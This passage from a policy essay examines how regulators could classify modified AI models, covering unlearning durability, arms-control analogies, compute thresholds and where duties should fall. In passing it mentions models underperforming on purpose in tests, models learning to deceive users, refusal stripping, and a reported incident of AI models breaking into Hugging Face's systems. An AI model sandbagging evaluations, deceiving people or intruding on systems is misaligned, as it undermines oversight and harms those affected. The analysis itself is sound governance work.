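| Filtering out documents, then unlearning after pre-training | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Filtering out medical tokens | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Filtering out documents, with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million | 0.01% |

The 0.10 million tokens is far below the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, probably in part because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles. A model might get better at that partly by learning how such articles are written. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one after about eight times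 as much fine-tuning as the table shows. An inspector could therefore get very different results for durability from two reasonable tests.

It is also unclear how durability changes with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fully restoring the lost performance took more resources in larger models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as models grew, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, while the advantage of suppression over filtering rose from 3-fold to 20-fold. All these models are far smaller than the trillion-parameter base model in the worked example.

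Even the most durable treatment in the table is undone by fine-tuning on 0.01% of the pre-training tokens. The one-third rule would make the modifier a provider only after about 3,300 times that much fine-tuning, so a firm could restore a dangerous capability to a converted model and stay far below the threshold.

Someone may not need to fine-tune the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied by a search tool, and none of the defences they tested withstood retrieval combined with fine-tuning. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that existing evaluations can't show that removal holds across outside sources of information and later updates.

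Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, a specialised attack helicopter stayed in its category even without its missiles. A finished model whose weights anyone can download should likewise stay in its class after unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability. If the hospital supplier or Firm B used unlearning on its version, the regulator should not reclassify it.

The case for a lower rating is stronger for the student model. Lee and colleagues found that a student trained from random weights on an unlearned model's outputs learned the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted capability. The developer could train a copy of the base model to forget virology, then distil that copy into the student. The inspector should still try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the student within a fixed budget, using more than one measure of success. The student should keep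 the higher rating until the test is over.

Developers can also plan for removal during pre-training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers knowledge of a chosen subject into designated weights. In a test with biology articles from Wikipedia, it gave a better trade-off between losing biology knowledge and keeping everything else than filtering did. This is closer to building an aircraft with a detachable weapons bay, but it doesn't help with models that are already trained.

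### Several criteria for a new model

The START I treaty used several measurements to decide whether a missile was a new type. An AI regulator could similarly look at compute, data and measured change in behaviour, and the classification would depend heavily on how it combined them.

If meeting any one criterion were enough, Firm A's version would count as new because of its compute, and DeepSeek-R1 and the s1 model would count because of their much higher mathematics scores. If a model had to meet all three, Firm A's version might not count because reinforcement learning needs little outside data, and R1 and s1 would not count because they used so little compute. Requiring only one criterion suits a duty to run new safety tests, since a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. Full provider duties are much more burdensome, so there's a case for requiring at least two criteria before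 imposing them.

The START I treaty used a missile's length to back up claims about its throw-weight, because inspectors could measure length. For AI models, performance is easier to check than training inputs, because anyone with access to a model can test it, while usually only the developer knows exactly how much compute and data went into it. A regulator should therefore rely mainly on test results, while watching for deliberate underperformance, and use declared compute as supporting evidence.

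Measuring change also requires an agreed starting point, which SALT II lacked for the Soviet SS-13 missile. An AI regulator could create one by having the original developer deposit its compute estimate, its test scores and a cryptographic hash of the weights (a short code that changes if anything in the file does). Firms that later modify the model would compare their versions with the original, so successive small changes would be counted together, and Firm B could look up the figure it needs.

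### Where the comparison fails

Arms-control treaties mostly capped quantities, while most AI rules assign duties. If START I undercounted a bomber's warheads, the total was off by a few, but it was clear which government owned the aircraft. If a regulator misclassifies Firm B's model, certain tests may never happen, and each of the four firms in the family can argue that another firm was responsible for them.

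It is also much easier to copy a model than to build a bomber. A country needed factories and years of work to add a hundred bombers. The worked example's base model is a two-terabyte file at two bytes per weight, and anyone who has it can copy it in hours. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall all the copies. A regulator therefore can't count copies, though it can hope to count kinds of model.

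A modified model also has no outward sign of what it can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has nothing comparable. Researchers are trying to infer a model's abilities from its internal workings, but their methods aren't yet good enough to persuade the whole field.

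*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter particles inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. Inspectors of an AI treaty might also have to examine software, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do.

Some of the treaties' most useful rules never depended on physical objects. START I's "warhead" was a unit of account, and its baselines were declarations on paper. Such rules seem workable for AI models that firms release or sell, because the regulator can obtain the model and compare it with the records. Statistical tests can show that two sets of weights share an origin, even after a lot of further training, and a hash can show which file a developer declared.

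It's much weaker for a derivative that nobody has declared. Baker describes how the original international safeguards on nuclear material focused on sites governments had declared and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Governments gave inspectors wider powers after discovering in 1991 how close Iraq had come to a bomb.

### What AI writers have taken from arms control

Baker expresses "qualified optimism" about verifying AI treaties. He reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian forces, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system of each kind had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems had some. He thinks the challenges of verifying AI treaties could be no worse than those of verifying nuclear treaties if researchers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing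 secrets and governments set up a modest system that they can expand later. He did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI.

His optimism covers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, which could, for example, keep tamper-evident logs of their activity. Most derivatives need far fewer chips. The s1 experiment needed 16.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a more ambitious proposal, which aims to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

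The draft counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, much as SALT II measured missiles against those tested by May 1979. Scher and colleagues explain that many existing models already exceed 10^24 FLOP, and that developers have published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can stop large modifications. Scher and colleagues cite START I, which required each side to phase out thousands of warheads, as a precedent for limits below current levels. They call their figures guesses and would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training.

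Suppose the base model in the worked example already existed when the agreement took effect. Its derivatives would fare as follows.

| Derivative | New training (FLOP) | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Next to none | Allowed |
| Vetted-user version | Little or none | Allowed |
| Hospital version | 6 × 10^21 | Allowed without approval |
| Student trained from random weights | 7.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
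| Student cut down from the base model's network | 7.2 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Firm A's version | 5 × 10^25 | Banned |
| Firm B's version | 2 × 10^25 | Banned |

The two students could have the same size and abilities, but one counts as a new model below 10^24 FLOP and the other as an old model with more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training. A developer would therefore have a reason to train a student from random weights on the old model's outputs, though inspectors could refuse approval, and the draft lets them reject any technique that isn't on an approved list.

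For this base model, the post-training limit is less than 0.1% of the original compute, and the EU's one-third threshold is 440 times the limit. Even so, the limit might not have stopped DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If R1's extra training took 5% of the compute, as it did of the chip hours, it used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly over the limit, but the real share was probably lower. The s1 fine-tuning used at most 1/4,000 of the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better use of fine-tuning could undermine the agreement, which is one reason they would also restrict research.

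Other proposals also focus on large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" that would block training above a critical amount of compute, either by limiting access to chips or by building controls into them. This could stop a new base model, but it would do little about derivatives made from existing models with small amounts of compute.

Low limits are also hard to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable as the threshold falls. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's post-training limit in about seven hours, and a hidden site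 with 1,000 would reach it in about three days.

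## Should the rules attach to models, developers or deployed systems?

If a regulator can't settle how many models a developer has made, it could attach duties to something else, such as the company that does the research or the finished system that people use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state laws and international frameworks by the think tank CSIS, finds that they broadly agree on duties such as assessing and reducing risks but differ on what to govern.

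### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a law on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, whatever models they have. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

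They compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. The law regulates drugs one product at a time, because what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory doesn't normally make that pill more dangerous.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's new training method, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weak model with that knowledge.

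The proposal would end most arguments about versions. A covered developer would report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system. The developer in the worked example would no longer have to decide whether its distilled student shares the base model's lifecycle, or whether publishing the student's training text takes the student out of the systemic-risk class.

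Somebody still has to judge what counts as a "substantial" gain, and the sample definition of covered research still depends on an aim to build models that can do a wide range of tasks, much like the EU's definition of a general-purpose model. But mistakes matter less here, because a firm that wrongly treats an update as minor misses one disclosure and remains subject to all the other duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against making coverage depend on dangerous capabilities, because this gives unregulated developers a reason not to look for them. This is a strong objection to using a capability threshold to decide whether a firm is regulated, but a weaker one to using a threshold to decide which safeguards an already regulated firm must adopt.

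### Spending, revenue and the small firm

California and Illinois already consider a company's size. California's SB 53 applies to firms that have trained a frontier model. The law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the firm and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois's SB 315 also has a $500 million revenue test.

Revenue is easy to check because accountants already audit it, but a revenue threshold can miss a large developer. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on research and sells nothing would avoid SB 53's heaviest duties, but a $1 billion spending threshold would cover it.

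Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept a mixed rule as an intermediate step. For example, training a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP could bring the whole company under the law. The developer would then have to count compute carefully for its first such model, but not for every later version. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is actively considering a different developer-level scheme, a self-regulatory organisation for AI. In the design Lawfare describes, the organisation's rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers.

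A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat companies under common control as one. Those tests should work here, since there are few frontier developers and a sudden reorganisation would be obvious.

Small firms that fine-tune powerful open models are a bigger problem. If an Nvidia H100 chip runs at 40% of its top speed and costs $2 an hour, Firm A's 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would cost about $70 million, and Firm B's 2 × 10^25 about $28 million. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, but even at a fifth of that efficiency Firm A would pay about $350 million. This work alone would not bring either firm's spending to $1 billion. Fine-tuning the s1 model took seven chip hours, which would cost $14 at the same rate, and greatly improved on its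 base model's mathematics score.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier become dangerous, rules for the largest developers may not be enough, though they expect such rules will still be necessary. They admit that they have no very good answer for what those rules would miss. They mention limits on who may possess or use such models, which they think would threaten personal liberty, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

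This limits what the proposal can do about derivatives. It works best for versions made by one large developer, but in the EU the lifecycle rule already settles most of those cases by treating the versions as one model. Disputes about models modified by outside firms are harder, and a spending threshold excludes most of those firms.

### Regulating the system that people use

One reason to regulate systems is that the same weights can perform very differently depending on what surrounds them. In 2023, Davidson and three co-authors estimated how much extra training compute would match the improvement from cheaper techniques, such as giving a model tools, prompting it better, and adding *scaffolding*, which is software that leads a model through a task in steps. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training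 compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Several of the techniques don't change the weights.

More computation at the time of use, known as *inference* compute, can have a similar effect. A model might reason at greater length, or try a problem many times and pick the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

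effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

Studies suggest that a tenfold increase in inference compute is often worth between half an order of magnitude and a full order of magnitude of pre-training compute. Using 0.7 as a rough midpoint, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which is close to a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Given the range in the studies, the answer could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

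The student's own training in the worked example took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the same formula implies that it would need about 43 times its usual inference compute to match a model at the EU's 10^25 threshold. The student has 1/125 as many parameters as the base model, so an answer using 43 times as many tokens would still take about a third as much compute as an ordinary answer from the base model.

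The rule of thumb can't hold for every task. Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks where someone can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, or where people also need a long time to think. Many techniques stop helping beyond some point, although developers have been pushing that point back. For example, OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini.

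If a regulator counted inference compute toward the threshold, a model's class would depend on its use. The same weights could be in the top class when used for a hard proof but not when used to translate a menu. Ord suggests keeping a training compute threshold but lowering it, perhaps to 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The student model would still fall just below that threshold.

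*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training compute is useful as a first screen but that regulators also need rules for inference. It argues that people who propose such rules rarely engage with the technical mechanisms that could implement them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on how AI is used are a poor way to deal with the most advanced models. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, its users are unlikely to notice and can't repair it. Such rules can also cover too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected decisions in areas such as employment. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. HB 1709 was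 badly drafted, and a narrower bill could avoid this problem, but the objection about deception applies however well legislators write the law.

### When does a changed system need a new assessment?

EU law covers high-risk AI systems as well as models, but the high-risk rules won't apply until late 2027 or 2028. The provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

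CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that an outside firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on responsibility for it. So does a firm that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use, even if it makes no technical change. For example, a company that connects a general chatbot to its recruitment process and has it rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE is a European think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the paper's series or contributed to it.

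CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, those changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It's less clear whether retraining the system every year on recent applications, or lowering the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, would count.

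The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version. Under the lifecycle rule, the two versions could count as the same model, yet the replacement could change the system's accuracy enough to require a new assessment. System-level rules have an advantage here, because the change in accuracy affects the retailer's applicants however the model's developer labels the new version.

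It can also be hard to define where a system begins and ends. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards, with alarms set partly by the first program's risk scores. An update that makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients changes those scores, and the second may then miss patients who are getting worse. The combination has become more dangerous, even though neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

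The test also needs a baseline, which a high-risk system gets from its first assessment. The provider can describe the system broadly there to leave room for later changes. A general-purpose assistant has no such assessment, so if staff start using it to summarise CVs, or an agent with access to company files starts comparing candidates without anyone having planned it, an official can't easily tell when the system's purpose changed.

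CERRE recommends leaving routine updates outside the rules, which would suit its corporate members. But it also suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. Some check of this kind seems necessary, because a provider that updates a system every week could otherwise change it completely without needing a new assessment.

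### The original developer, the modifier, or both?

When one firm alters another's model, a regulator can place duties on either firm. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung compare these options with relying on existing liability law and voluntary guidance.

The best argument for regulating the original developer is that one well-resourced firm can act before thousands of others build on its work. It could test how easily someone might make its model dangerous, leave a safety margin for likely changes, and vet customers before letting them fine-tune. It could also stop customers from fine-tuning with more than, say, 10% of the original training compute, or do extra checks before allowing it.

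Much of this depends on the developer controlling the model, so it doesn't work once the developer has published the weights. Even for a closed model, strict duties could lead the developer to ban useful modifications or keep long records of what its customers do.

A modifier knows its own data and purpose, and the regulator can act against it directly if it has duties. But many modifiers are small firms that know little about how the original developer built the model. They may damage the model's safeguards without realising it, and the cost of compliance could keep some out of the market.

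*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* recommends starting with guidance and duties on original developers, then regulating some modifiers if the evidence supports it. In early 2025, its authors found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it's hard to show that a modification caused the harm. They sketch a test for which modifiers to cover:

1. The original model must already be subject to regulation.
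2. The modifier must either have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or have another reason to believe that the risk may now be unacceptable.

That other reason could be a warning from the original developer, a large gain in a dangerous skill, or heavy use of compute. The paper suggests the compute cutoff might start at 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model. A modifier that meets both conditions would register with the authorities and then show either that its changes hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had put effective protections in place.

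This would be better targeted than a share of compute alone, because it would cover a firm that uses little compute to strip out a model's refusals. However, the first condition would exclude some important cases. Rough estimates put Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so Cursor's extensive retraining of it wouldn't count if the rules covered only changes to systemic-risk models. The second condition would miss a firm that unknowingly makes a model deceptive by training it on bad data.

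In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a broader test, under which a modifier would normally become a provider if it exceeded the one-third threshold or if a structured review of the likely consequences revealed major risks. The review would also cover changes that don't alter the weights. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass, but connecting it to a nuclear oversight agency's files probably wouldn't.

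The difficulty is deciding where to stop. They would treat fine-tuning on news reports about individuals as substantial because the model might invent accusations against someone. By the same reasoning, the hospital supplier could become a provider because its model might invent a diagnosis. The rules would then cover much of the routine specialisation that the Commission's threshold was meant to exclude.

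Hacker and Holweg's proposal for divided testing is easier to support. The original developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier would test the altered version in the setting where people will use it. They also want the developer to keep a copy of the base model, so that investigators can run the same prompts on both versions and find out where a harmful answer came from. This would often help, but a harmless answer from the base model doesn't prove that the modifier was at fault, because fine-tuning can bring out an ability that was already in the weights.

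They also propose a database of general-purpose models and modifications. It would fill a gap that CERRE identifies in the rules for high-risk systems, where the AI Act doesn't appear to require an outside modifier to tell the original provider about a change. The original provider, however, must help a firm that becomes a new provider, for example with information and technical access, unless it has clearly prohibited others from turning its system into a high-risk one.

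Liability for harm is a separate matter. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model should also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability law, so it could owe compensation for defects. Courts can deal with harms that no regulator foresaw, but only after they happen. A victim may also struggle to prove which firm was careless.

There's a good case for requiring the original developer to look for hidden abilities before release and the modifier to test the effects of its own data. Registration and a short test report would cost a modifier far less than a provider's full duties, so a regulator could ask for them at a much lower level of risk.

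### Models used only inside a company

Rules that begin when a firm sells or releases a model can miss what happens before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. OpenAI said in its technical report that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) discusses the incident in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that companies can't assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it outside the AI Act.

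CERRE reads recital 97 of the Act as generally exempting a firm's own model if the firm uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so Firm A, whose modification makes it the provider of such a model, would probably owe duties even if nobody outside the firm ever used its version. A firm with a less capable model could gradually lose the exemption as a back-office tool became part of a service to customers.

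But the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could use a model internally for months and say it was still in development. Developers also test new versions on public comparison sites or with selected customers, and CERRE finds it unclear whether this counts as placing them on the market.

Regulating the developer avoids much of this uncertainty. The reports Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover models that a company was training or storing as well as those it had released. Their example is a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. The danger in that case could depend partly on the company's other systems and staff.

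### The worked example under each approach

The table assumes that only the original developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and that no outside firm has knowingly weakened the model's safeguards. The last column uses the test from *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* and counts 10^24 FLOP (10% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold) as heavy use of compute. It also assumes that a regulator has placed duties on the original developer.

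| Firm | Duties attach to the model (current EU rules) | Duties attach to the developer | Duties attach to high-risk systems | Duties on both developer and modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Systemic-risk duties for the base model, its versions and perhaps the student | Duties for the whole company | Only if it provides a high-risk system | Tests the base model and likely modifications |
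| Hospital supplier, selling a discharge-letter tool | None | None | Probably none | None, unless it has reason to suspect an unacceptable risk |
| Hospital supplier, selling a triage tool | None | None | Full high-risk duties | None, unless it has reason to suspect an unacceptable risk |
| Firm A | Systemic-risk duties | None | Only if it provides a high-risk system | Probably registers and shows that the risk is acceptable |
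| Firm B | None, if it can estimate the original's compute | None | Only if it provides a high-risk system | Probably the same as Firm A |
| A customer that gives the student tools and far more inference | None | None | Only if it provides a high-risk system | Possibly, if the student counts as a regulated model |

The hospital supplier's two products use the same weights, and only the system-level rules distinguish between them. Firm A could sell a powerful general assistant and have no duties under the developer-level or system-level rules, so a regulator that dropped model-level duties would need another way to cover that case. The customer's position in the last row still depends on whether the student model counts as part of the base model or as a separate, smaller model.
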